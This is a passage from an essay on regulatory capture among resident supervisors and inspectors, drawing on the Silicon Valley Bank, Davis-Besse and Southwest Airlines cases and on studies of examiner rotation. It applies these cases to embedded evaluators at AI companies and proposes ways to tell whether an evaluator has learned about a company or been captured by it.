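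In late 2021 examiners issued six findings about the bank's handling of liquidity (its ability to pay depositors on demand), yet the Fed kept rating its liquidity as satisfactory. This does look like misplaced trust, and capture could explain it. But supervisors told Barr's team that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. No written policy required this. They had picked it up from internal discussions and their superiors' behavior, so if they absorbed a view from people around them, it came from the Fed's leadership rather than from the bank.

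Thin staffing and slow procedure also played a part. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37% while the number of Fed supervision staff fell by 3%. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, which moved it into a more demanding supervisory programme. Its new supervisory team did not issue its first ratings until August 2022. In an earlier report, *Bank Supervision* (2019), GAO had urged the Fed to update its guidelines for escalating supervisory concerns. The Fed neither agreed nor disagreed, and GAO reported after the bank failed that the Fed had still not updated them.

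Barr was not a neutral investigator, since he favoured stricter rules than his predecessor and his review partly blamed the looser approach he had inherited. Favouritism towards the bank seems unlikely. Its chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, whose staff supervised it, but directors of regional Fed banks take no part in supervision, and the examiners had 31 findings open against the bank. Supervision seems to have failed mainly because the Fed was slow to act on problems that its examiners had largely seen. More independent-minded examiners might have found a little more, but they would have faced the same delays.

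### Resident bank examination in 2026

The pressure that Fed staff described to Barr was informal, but since late 2025 the leaders of the banking agencies have openly told examiners to concentrate on "material financial risk". When the Federal Reserve (2025) released its new principles, Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, said that they sharpened supervision and did not narrow it. She also planned to cut the supervision division's staff by roughly 30%, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025). In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) told staff to note a "significant shift in direction" and not to assume that past practices should continue.

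By June 2026 the Fed rated roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets as well managed, a sharp rise from 2024. It had revised its rating system in the meantime (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). Some banks may have improved, but the figure could have risen without any bank improving or any examiner changing her mind. Anyone who measured capture by counting favourable ratings would have mistaken a change that officials had announced in advance for a sharp rise in capture.

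The other two agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, made similar changes. In August they finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far they can look back, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in September Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, announced limits on the number of days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee.

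These limits may not affect examiners who are truly resident at banks. In congressional testimony in June, the OCC (2026) listed "workday limits on examinations" among its reforms for community banks, while the OCC's *Office Locations* page describes a continuous on-site presence at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets and at those with a foreign parent. In *One Year Accomplishments*, a July speech to OCC staff, Gould (2026) promised more direct checking of the larger banks' balance sheets and shorter deadlines for fixing problems. So resident examination continues at the largest banks, but under leaders who want examiners to raise fewer kinds of objection.

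The Fed is meanwhile reorganising its supervision into five regions, each under one leader, according to Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, as reported in Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Whether or not those policies are right, an elected government can make a whole body of examiners more lenient far faster than years of sharing offices with bankers could.

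### Davis-Besse and the resident nuclear inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting inspectors at American power plants in the late 1970s, and extended the programme to every operating plant after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. It has normally put at least two inspectors at each site. They work from an office that the operator must provide free of charge. They walk through the control room, attend the morning meeting and read the condition reports that plant staff file when they notice something wrong. Plant staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector is on the way.

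The NRC has long assumed that this closeness is risky. Inspectors may not own shares in the companies it licenses. The inspection manual tells them to keep a social distance from plant staff, tells their managers to watch for a loss of objectivity, and limits how long inspectors may stay at one site. Banks' resident examiners had some similar rules, but the NRC had built its programme around such rules. Even so, the rules did not prevent one of the NRC's worst failures.

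In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, designed to resist corrosion rather than contain pressure, was holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

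#### What the inspectors saw

The corrosion had gone on for years and left signs. Rust particles clogged radiation monitor filters so quickly that staff had to replace them every day or two instead of the usual once a month. Boric acid repeatedly coated the air coolers inside the reactor building. During a refuelling shutdown in April 2000, workers photographed rust-red deposits streaming from openings around the lid and filed a condition report. NRC inspectors at the site knew about several of these signs. The agency's inspector general later found that inspectors had also known about the condition report and had not pursued it.

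The simplest explanation is that the inspectors did not understand what they were looking at. Many engineers believed that boric acid would dry to a fairly harmless powder on a hot reactor lid, and the NRC did not treat corrosion from the acid as an urgent danger. GAO investigated in 2004 and found that the inspectors had not recognised the importance of the signs or passed them to more senior officials. A plant produces thousands of condition reports a year, and one about a familiar nuisance would not stand out.

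The inspectors therefore shared a mistaken assumption with the plant's staff. They may have picked it up from the staff, which would be cognitive capture, but they could also have arrived with it, because much of the industry and the NRC believed the same thing. A new inspector from another plant would probably have made the same mistake. A corrosion specialist might have helped, or someone who considered the filters, the coolers and the photograph together and asked where so much rust was coming from.

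The NRC also regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, which GAO thought had led the agency to ask fewer questions. The NRC's own task force found that the regional office was short of staff for the plant and was concentrating on plants with worse records. Inspecting good plants less is reasonable, but it makes a good reputation harder to lose, because fewer people are looking for evidence against it.

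The operator, FirstEnergy, also gave the NRC inaccurate accounts of how thoroughly it had inspected and cleaned the lid. In 2006 it admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. An operator can also deceive an inspector who hasn't been captured, but a resident who had looked at the lid during the 2000 shutdown could have checked FirstEnergy's account.

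#### The delayed shutdown

NRC headquarters, hundreds of miles away, decided to let the plant keep running. In August 2001, after dangerous cracks were found in another plant's nozzles, the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next planned refuelling, at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but senior officials instead agreed to let the company run it until 16 February.

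In December 2002 the inspector general concluded that the NRC had accepted this compromise largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC had informally begun to require absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although the law allowed it to close one if it merely lacked reasonable assurance of safety. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected this account and defended the decision as a reasonable technical judgement about a few weeks of extra risk.

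Meserve had a point, because the officials were worried about cracked nozzles and did not know about the hole, which the extra weeks did little to create. But the inspector general's account fits Buiter's description of cognitive capture quite well. Officials with nothing to gain gave a company's costs a great deal of weight, and the burden of proof moved from the operator to the regulator. Barr's team heard of a similar demand for more evidence at the Fed twenty years later. If this was capture, it affected people who did not work at the plant, so removing the resident inspectors would not have prevented it.

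The officials had the power to act, and their staff had already written the order, so weak powers can't explain what happened, though caution about using them could. An order to close a plant can lead to a legal fight, and an agency that has rarely issued such an order may delay it even if it has no sympathy for the company.

### Southwest Airlines and the inspectors who objected

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assigns an office of inspectors to each large airline. The inspectors may deal with the same managers for years, though they are not based inside the company as resident supervisors are. The office for Southwest Airlines was near the airline's headquarters in Dallas.

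In March 2007 Southwest told the office that it had missed compulsory checks for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s, which had flown for up to nine months without them. An FAA programme let airlines avoid penalties by reporting their own violations, provided they stopped the violation at once. The supervisor in charge of maintenance inspections accepted Southwest's report under this programme and let the aircraft keep flying. They made another 1,451 flights over about nine days before Southwest finished the checks, which found cracks in six of the aircraft.

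Two inspectors in the same office, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected. Boutris had been trying to raise problems with the airline's maintenance records since 2003, but the supervisor had blocked him. The two men eventually took their evidence outside the office and testified to a U.S. House committee in April 2008. The FAA had proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million the month before, and the airline later settled for $7.5 million.

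Southwest had told the FAA office exactly what was wrong, and the aircraft could not legally fly without the checks, so neither ignorance nor weak powers can explain the nine days. The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated and described the office's relationship with the airline as overly collaborative. Southwest's manager for dealings with the FAA had worked in the same FAA office and was a friend of the supervisor. The supervisor may sincerely have thought that a safe airline could be trusted for another week, or he may have been doing a friend a favour. The evidence of undue closeness is clearer than the evidence that his view of the risk had changed.

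The closeness was easier to justify because the FAA had been encouraging its inspectors to treat airlines as partners and even as customers. This approach makes sense in aviation, where regulators learn a lot from problems that airlines report voluntarily. But the programme's rules required the violation to stop, so the supervisor went further than the policy allowed. National managers also bear some blame for missing the pattern. The inspector general found that 21 important inspections of Southwest were at least five years overdue.

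Boutris and Peters worked in the same office as the supervisor and oversaw the same airline, yet they judged it quite differently from him. Their dissent shows that close contact does not affect everyone in an office equally, though two people are too few to show what protects against capture. An independent panel that the government appointed in 2008 found that inspectors across the FAA understood their job in widely different ways, with some inclined to cooperate and others to enforce. The supervisor's role put him in regular contact with the airline's managers, which may have strengthened a tendency he already had.

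The scandal also made the FAA stricter. In April 2008 American Airlines cancelled more than 3,000 flights after FAA inspectors questioned how it had secured wiring in its MD-80 jets. Critics thought the agency was making up for its earlier laxity and that passengers were suffering for it. Inspectors who have just seen colleagues disgraced for leniency have a reason to be strict that, like the earlier reasons for leniency, has little to do with the condition of the aircraft.

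The trouble at the Southwest office continued long after the supervisor from 2007 lost his post there. In 2020 the inspector general reported that the office had let the airline carry passengers on 88 used aircraft, bought from foreign carriers, before anyone had confirmed that they met American standards. Some of the leniency therefore probably came from the office's habits or the FAA's general approach to airlines, and replacing one person who had grown too close to the airline had not been enough to change either.

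## Does working on site make supervisors lenient or better informed?

Official inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong. Hardly anyone investigates a lenient judgement that turned out to be right, so a history of failures makes on-site supervision look worse than it is. Such a history also doesn't show why a supervisor might agree with a firm more over time. She may have absorbed the firm's view of risk or learned that the firm was right about things that look alarming from outside.

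Counting how often a supervisor agrees with the company won't show whether she has become lenient or better informed. Suppose an evaluator at an AI company disputes 20 of the company's 100 risk ratings in her first month and 5 a year later. The number of disputes would fall by the same amount whether she had checked the other 15 ratings and found them sound or the company's staff had worn her down.

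A supervisor who is learning more about a company should have bad surprises as well as good ones. If she thinks a flaw has a 50% chance of being serious, and a check will leave her at either 10% or 90%, she should consider the two results equally likely, because otherwise she should have started from a different figure. The average of the estimates she expects to reach after seeing new evidence must equal her present estimate. So if evaluators' estimates of danger fall year after year, in one company after another, somebody is making a systematic mistake. But the mistake may be newcomers' excessive alarm rather than experienced evaluators' leniency, and we can't tell which from the fall alone.

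### Carpenter's standard of evidence

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, thinks people call regulators captured far too readily. Carpenter and Moss define capture as requiring intent on the industry's part, and they base a standard of proof on that definition. Anyone who claims capture must give an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be proved wrong, and must show that the industry's actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift away from it. Showing that a firm had a motive or benefited is not enough. They compare this to a murder inquiry in which a son's bitter quarrel with his father days before the killing makes him a reasonable suspect but would not convict him.

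In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney predicted that the older such a commission got, the more inclined it would be to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted.

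Statistical studies often have a similar gap. Many find that an agency's decisions match the industry's wishes, but Carpenter and Moss (2013) note in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that few rule out other explanations. The public may want the same thing as the industry, or the agency may have had good reason to give weight to some feature of the firms.

Some famous cases of regulatory capture have looked weaker on re-examination. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers took this as a favour to existing stations, sparing them new competitors. But according to Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, engineers, manufacturers and amateurs all opposed a wider band for their own reasons. The broadcasters disagreed among themselves, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.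 The evidence of capture is stronger for the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, because some of its officials took bribes and excessive gifts. Even there, one contributor to the book found a broad public consensus behind the agency's emphasis on producing energy.

Another contributor, Nolan McCarty, offers an explanation that is directly relevant to AI. When a subject is so complex that regulators need the industry's specialised information, their decisions may seem to favour the industry even if they are pursuing the public interest. Moss and Carpenter add in *Conclusion* that this may sometimes be the best available result if the alternatives are banning the activity or leaving it alone. Wallach objects that McCarty's model assumes firms completely understand the social costs of what they do. That assumption is especially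 weak for AI companies, which do not fully understand their own models.

Carpenter and Moss set the same requirements for cultural capture as for any other kind, including intent, and concede that this strict standard may miss some real cases. Wallach adds that it is often impossible to tell from the evidence whether a business has captured an agency or persuaded it with good arguments. For an evaluator whose hosts don't want to mislead her, it seems sensible to drop the requirement of intent but still require a critic to show that her judgement shifted more than the evidence justified, and that contact with the company caused the shift.

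The critic would also need a benchmark. Writing for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests comparing a regulator's decisions with the intent of the statutes behind them. For an embedded evaluator, the nearest equivalent may be the company's own safety policy, but a test based on that policy would adopt the company's view of how much risk is tolerable. Measuring how the risk itself changes avoids part of this problem, and economists have done this in banking.

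### Two examiners for the same bank

Under a 1994 US law, state and federal agencies began taking turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. A timetable determined which agency came next, regardless of the bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare state and federal examiners, based on 45,102 ratings of 6,626 mostly small banks from 1996 to 2010.

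The same bank tended to get a worse rating from federal examiners than from state examiners. The average difference was only about 0.1 on the five-point scale, but ratings seldom change, so this was about a third of the typical variation in a single bank's rating. Federal examiners made 62% of the 5,946 downgrades and 69% of the downgrades to 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the score for a bank's management, which probably leaves the most to an examiner's discretion. Some banks also seem to have tidied their books in the six months before a federal visit, so the real difference may have been larger.

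The state examiners' leniency looks more like error than local knowledge. If they had been more lenient because they knew local businesses better and saw strengths that federal examiners missed, the banks they rated more kindly should have fared no worse afterwards. But a one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's past gap between federal and state ratings made it 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", one rated 4 or 5. This held after controlling for the bank's average past rating and the size of past disagreements in either direction.

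That conclusion is less secure than the gap itself. Too few banks failed for the researchers to predict failure directly. Examiners decide which banks count as problem banks, so a federal examiner who had long thought poorly of a bank could have helped the prediction come true. States with more bank failures also had larger gaps, but this link disappeared when the researchers accounted for the rate of problem banks. That result is hard to interpret because the two rates overlap a good deal. Agarwal and colleagues say that reading these patterns as cause and effect would require further assumptions.

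The leniency doesn't look much like cognitive capture either. It was greatest when the local economy was weak, and a one-standard-deviation rise in state unemployment widened the gap by about half. State officials may have wanted to protect local jobs and lending without sharing the bankers' view of risk. The gap was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training, and in states where more examiners had over five years' experience. The finding about experience is slight evidence against the idea that examiners become more lenient with years in the job, but it was statistically weak and measured experience as an examiner rather than time at one bank. Both agencies also sent visiting teams, so the study includes no resident examiners.

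The same law also allowed a comparison of these banks before and after the alternation began. Previously, state and federal regulators had overseen them at the same time. Afterwards, the banks' ratings improved by about 0.08 relative to similar banks and savings institutions outside the scheme, and they reported fewer bad loans. Real improvements at the banks could explain both changes, but so could less thorough examinations, and the second explanation fits the rest of the study better.

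### More attention and less distance

Supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using differences between Federal Reserve districts. Records of supervisors' time showed that the largest banks in each district got extra attention, even after allowing for their size, complexity and risk. A bank could therefore receive more scrutiny than a similar one elsewhere merely because its district had few bigger banks. Hirtle and colleagues matched such pairs and found that the banks that got more attention held less risky loans, were less volatile and suffered less in industry downturns, yet grew as fast and were as profitable. In a 2016 summary, they reported that these banks' stock returns were lower in proportion to their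 lower risk.

More contact should not have made banks safer if it had made supervisors too lenient to restrain them. Its benefits seem to have outweighed any leniency it produced. But the study measured attention, and a supervisor can give a bank a lot of attention without working on site. Extra hours may also come from additional supervisors, who bring a fresh perspective as well as more time. All three researchers worked at the New York Fed, which has an interest in the answer. Other economists have used different methods, including distance from supervisors' offices, and an overview by Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, reports that more intensively supervised banks have less volatile income.

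Evidence on supervisors' distance from banks bears more directly on the question of residence. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied the effects of a US bank regulator closing some of its field offices. Banks those offices had supervised paid out cash, took on more debt relative to their capital and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time. These changes raised their risk of failure, and distance from their supervisors accounted for at least some of the effect. In an earlier summary, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), Gopalan and colleagues concluded that the benefits of local supervision outweighed any resulting conflicts of interest.

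If a bank takes more risk after its supervisors move away, it was presumably holding back while they were near. Supervisors who had fully adopted the bank's view of risk would not have restrained it, so this is fairly good evidence that most of these supervisors hadn't adopted that view. However, they worked from field offices, which are outside the bank, like the shared offices that the OCC's foreign reviewers preferred to large resident teams. Closing a field office might also have left a bank with examiners who didn't know it, in which case some of the extra risk came from lost knowledge rather than from distance.

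Closeness was therefore associated with leniency among the state examiners but with restraint in the field offices, possibly because the supervisors answered to different people. A state agency has a local economy to protect, whereas the field offices belonged to a larger regulator whose duties did not change when it closed them. If that is right, an embedded evaluator's distance from the company matters less than who sets her aims. But supervisors in these studies were not randomly assigned to be based inside a firm or to visit it, and nobody recorded their beliefs in both their first and twelfth months.

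### Tests that could separate learning from capture

An AI company and its evaluators could get a more direct answer if they kept the evidence behind each judgement. They could take forty findings from an evaluator's second year, remove her ratings and have people who have never worked at the company rate them from the files. If these raters are no harsher than she was, the evidence supports her. If they are harsher, she may be captured, or she may know something that isn't in the files. She would then write down what she knows and how she checked it, and a new group would rate the findings with her notes included. If her test results bring the new ratings into line with hers, she had probably learned something. If the new group is still harsher, or if only reassurances from staff persuade it to agree with her, capture becomes more likely.

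A serious weakness of blind rereading is that readers see only what the evaluator chose to investigate and record. If she stopped testing part of the system because everyone at the company trusted it, the files will show no sign of a problem there. Readers with the same training may also share her assumptions, as much of the nuclear industry shared a mistaken assumption about boric acid.

A handover between evaluators gives a second comparison, because the newcomer can rate every open finding before she sees her predecessor's ratings. If each newcomer starts out harsher and softens over the following year, the cause could be capture, but it could also be that people overreact when they don't yet know the systems. To help distinguish the two, she should repeat her predecessor's checks in her first weeks, before she knows the staff well. If the checks lead her to the same ratings, her predecessor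 had good grounds for them. If she reaches those ratings only after months of meetings, and without new test results, the company's influence is the more likely cause. Handover dates should be fixed in advance, as they were for the bank examiners, because an evaluator who leaves after a quarrel or an incident would distort the comparison.

Such comparisons will be slow because a small team produces few findings. Suppose one evaluator rates 50% of findings serious and her successor rates 35% of a different set serious. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers would need about 170 findings from each. They would need fewer if both evaluators rated the same findings, though a team of six may still have to pool its results with teams at other companies.

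Rereading and handovers can reveal that two people disagree, but only later events can show which was right. So that events can test their judgements, evaluators would have to state them as probabilities, such as the chance that a given flaw will let an attack through within a year. Their forecasts could then be graded with the Brier score, a standard measure on which lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

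Suppose an evaluator gives each of 100 flaws a 50% chance of proving serious when she arrives, and a 20% chance a year later. Her first forecasts get a Brier score of 0.25 however many flaws prove serious (lower is better). If 20 prove serious, her later forecasts score 0.16, so her year on site made her more accurate. If 50 prove serious, they score 0.34, and her first forecasts were more accurate. The two sets score the same if 35 flaws prove serious.

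Serious incidents at AI companies may be too rare to score judgements against, as bank failures were for Agarwal and colleagues, so evaluators might have to count lesser outcomes, such as whether a new team of testers can exploit the flaw. Harsh judgements are also difficult to score, because a company that promptly fixes whatever its evaluator calls serious will prevent the incidents that would have proved her right, and her warnings will look like false alarms. Lenient judgements, which are the ones capture would distort, are easier to score because they usually leave the flaw in place, where later attacks can test it.

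## Does rotating supervisors help?

Rotation rules move a supervisor to another firm or task after a fixed time. Many agencies schedule these handovers in the hope of preventing leniency, and a handover can also expose it. If a supervisor's judgement drifts towards the firm's view as she gets to know the people there, moving her early enough stops the drift, and her successor has no past decisions at the firm to defend. But the departing supervisor takes with her most of what she has learned about the firm.

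The classic account is Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960), a study of the US Forest Service. District rangers lived far from their superiors, in small communities of people who made their living from the forest and often wanted more from it than the Service's rules allowed. Kaufman, a political scientist, thought the rangers were in obvious danger of adopting their neighbours' views, and wondered why they followed headquarters' policies so faithfully. Part of his answer was that the Service transferred its young foresters too often for them to form strong local ties. Only the Service stayed the same from post to post, so they came to identify with it.

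This fits the experiments in which reminding auditors of their profession weakened their loyalty to a client. But the Forest Service also hired people with similar training, gave them a thick manual, made them keep daily diaries and inspected them regularly. Kaufman studied five districts and had no comparable agency that left its rangers in place, so his book is better evidence of how rotation could work than of how much difference it made.

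### How long supervisors may stay

Current limits range from about three to ten years. The European Central Bank normally appoints the head of a bank's supervisory team for three to five years. American bank regulators mostly aim for a five-year limit for the examiner in charge of a large bank.

The partner who leads the audit of a listed American company and the second partner who reviews the work may also serve for only five years, and must then stay off that client's audit for another five. Before the Enron scandal, a lead partner could serve for seven years and return after two, according to *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017).

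The NRC has loosened its rotation rule. In September 2025 it raised the limit for resident inspectors from seven years to ten, according to the memo *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). Its stated reason was difficulty filling the posts, and the memo doesn't mention objectivity. Commissioner Hanson wrote in *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2025) that requiring inspectors to move at least every seven years made it hard to recruit and keep them. The Commission also let residents work from home full time for up to three years at the end of a tour, so that they wouldn't have to move.

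The NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-028* (June 2026) extended the ten-year limit to residents at nuclear fuel plants and added guidance on their objectivity. The NRC (2026) instructions for those plants require a resident to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. This gives her a point of comparison for her own plant, which the OCC's foreign reviewers thought long-serving bank examiners lacked. A new resident normally overlaps with the outgoing one for about three months.

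The NRC also grades itself on whether its residents get varied experience, which is meant to protect their objectivity. Its grade for 2025 was red, the worst. It blamed the government shutdown late in the year and expected the grade to improve in 2026. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported on an investigation into inconsistent guidance about residents' tours and objectivity. The NRC has worried about capture for nearly fifty years and evidently still finds its rotation rules hard to apply.

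### What newcomers find

Florida restaurant inspections allow a fairly clean comparison, because the same inspector may visit a restaurant several times before a colleague takes over. After adjusting for differences in inspectors' strictness, Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had reported on a second visit. Improvements at the restaurants can't explain this, because they would have left fewer violations for the new inspector to find.

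Jin and Lee think the likely cause is that inspectors look harder the first time. An inspector may stop checking the fridge because it was fine last year, without liking the owner or sharing his view of hygiene, but the effect on her report is much the same as if she did. A resident supervisor can also stop testing whatever has always worked. However, a newcomer may just list more trivial faults, so a higher count doesn't always mean a better inspection.

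In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found a similar pattern among private auditors who check working conditions in the factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. An abstract that Toffel (2015) posted while the paper was in draft gives the sample as nearly 17,000 audits. A later Harvard Business School summary of this research lists auditors new to the factory and unannounced visits among the features of the most precise audits.

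Some of those factories may have had fewer violations because they fixed what the auditor found the first time, and who pays the auditor probably matters too. But the same study found that teams with less experience or training also reported fewer violations. Auditors can therefore miss things because they are too familiar with a factory or because they lack experience or training. A rotation rule that reduces familiarity could make inexperience a bigger problem if the agency has to fill posts with beginners.

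#### Medical devices and later recalls

The best evidence on judgement comes from medical device factories, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) looked at whether a plant's products were later recalled, which neither the plant nor the inspector can easily manipulate. They chose this measure because a fall in the number of violations might mean only that a plant had improved, George Ball told Today's Medical Developments.

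*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (INFORMS, 2017) describes a study that matched 4,767 inspections with 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years. An inspection's outcome predicted later recalls well only if the investigator had never inspected that plant before. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second inspection of a plant, and 57% higher after the third.

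The figure for third visits needs some caution. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists only 171 of them, compared with 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, and a plant inspected three times in seven years may be one the FDA was already worried about. That would not explain the finding about prediction as easily, because even if troubled plants got more repeat visits, an investigator who was still judging well should have been able to tell the worse ones from the better ones.

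Recalls may rise partly because the investigator overlooks more and partly because managers who know her expect this and relax their standards. Enno Siemsen, another of the researchers, favours the second explanation. It resembles a case in which banks took more risk after their regulator closed its field offices. Either explanation would be a reason to rotate investigators, but only the first involves a change in the investigator's own judgement.

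The researchers estimated, from a calculation rather than a trial, that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, and add $800,000 to the FDA's travel costs. That is about $8,000 per recall avoided, surely less than most recalls cost. The FDA might not need to bar return visits, because never sending the same investigator twice in a row was enough to remove the familiarity effect in the researchers' calculations. About 73% of repeat visits in the data were consecutive, with no other investigator visiting in between.

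All of these inspectors were visitors. A resident has far more opportunity both to learn and to grow familiar, and the three studies can't show how residency changes the balance between the two.

### Rotation as a protection against bribery

Governments often rotate officials for a different reason, to prevent bribery. Bribery depends on trust, because an official who takes a bribe must usually believe that the briber will keep quiet and pay again. The German federal government adopted rotation as a precaution against bribery, and *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004) reports a laboratory test of the idea.

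An earlier version, Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999), describes the game in full. A player acting as a firm could offer up to nine units of play money to another acting as an official. If the official accepted, the experimenter tripled the amount she received, and both players ran a 0.3% risk of losing everything. She then chose between an honest option and a harmful one. Compared with the honest option, the harmful one gave the firm 20 more units, cost her six, and took three from each of the 16 other people in the session. In some sessions, pairs stayed together for all 30 rounds, while in others a computer re-paired the players each round.

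Changing partners reduced the average bribe offer by 43.7%, from 2.93 units to 1.65. Officials whose partners changed chose the harmful option in 14.3% of rounds, compared with 43.3% for officials in fixed pairs. They refused bribes no more often, but were less likely to do the firm a favour in return.

Later experiments had mostly similar results. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when dealing with strangers, and that German firms offered strangers fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer.

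This is good evidence that rotation reduces material capture, at least in a simple game. It has little to do with cognitive capture, because nobody in the game had to judge anything. The players had a printed table of payoffs, so an official who chose the harmful option knew exactly how much the others would lose. Rotation ends an exchange of favours by separating the two sides, but a supervisor who has come to think that most alarms are false may well keep that belief at her next firm.

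### Audit partners

Audit partners, like resident supervisors, deal with the same firm year after year. Rotating them appears to help in China but makes little apparent difference in the United States.

Before a Chinese company publishes its accounts, its auditor may require changes to the draft. Lennox, Wu and Zhang obtained records of these changes, which are normally private, for *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* Partners required changes more often in the last year before a compulsory rotation, and their successors did so more often in the first year after it. A new partner's fresh perspective could explain only the second increase, since the departing partners had already audited the same company for years. They presumably took more care because they knew that a colleague would soon be reading their files.

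Required changes are a fairly direct measure of judgement and the willingness to act on it, though they could also rise because the drafts got worse. They also suggest that some of rotation's benefit comes before anybody moves, because people expect someone to check their work.

Gipper and colleagues used confidential data from the US audit regulator on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014. The data included 3,852 changes of lead partner, 62% of them compulsory. Signs of a poor audit, such as suspicious accounting adjustments and faults that the regulator's inspectors found, generally didn't become more common over a partner's five-year term. For some of the accounting measures, the tests would have detected a yearly change of less than 0.1% of a company's assets, so the result isn't just due to too little data.

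The one sign of fresh eyes was that companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change of audit partner. But accounts prepared in those years were no less likely to contain errors, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), which covers the version of the study later published in a journal. Gipper, Hail and Leuz again report little support for fresh-look benefits in the abstract of that version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*.

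The same article describes a study by Robert Whited and three colleagues, who searched 1.3 million company filings and identified 171 compulsory changes of partner between 2003 and 2019. They found no improvement afterwards and some evidence of more errors in the accounts, but urged caution because they had so few cases.

#### Why the American results differ

American partners leave after five years, so the data can't show how well they would audit after seven or ten. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline, or that lawsuits, investors and the regulator keep auditors careful anyway. Firth, Rui and Wu offer some support for the second explanation in *How Do Various Forms of Auditor Rotation Affect Audit Quality?* They found that Chinese auditors were more likely to qualify their opinion of a company's accounts after a compulsory change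 of partner, but only in regions with weaker markets and legal institutions. Rotation may therefore add little where markets and courts already keep auditors careful.

Audit firms also try to smooth the change from one partner to the next. At large clients, the incoming partner often shadows the outgoing one, and at other clients she works extra hours in her first year. These practices protect the client from a beginner's mistakes, but may also pass on her predecessor's assumptions. Changing the audit firm is a sharper break. In the first year, the new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's controls, but the regulator's inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new firm's work. Newcomers apparently notice more problems even though they understand the client less well. However, companies that change auditors are often in trouble, which may explain part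 of both results.

Studies of partner rotation can overstate its benefits if they include partners who left early. When a partner moved before the five years were up without an obvious reason such as retirement or promotion, the year before the move had usually been worse than normal, with more corrections and more faults found by inspectors. Audit firms seem to remove some partners because their work is poor. Anyone comparing those audits before and after the change would credit rotation with an improvement that came from replacing a weak auditor.

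A short cooling-off period can undo some of the benefit of rotation. China lets an audit partner return to a client after two years, and *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* finds that those who return tend to treat the client more favourably. The old partner was more likely to return if the replacement had required large changes to the accounts just before the two years ended, which suggests that some clients wait for the auditor they preferred. CUHK Business School raises a related doubt about rotation in China, where close ties between the departing and arriving auditors may mean that little changes except who signs the audit report.

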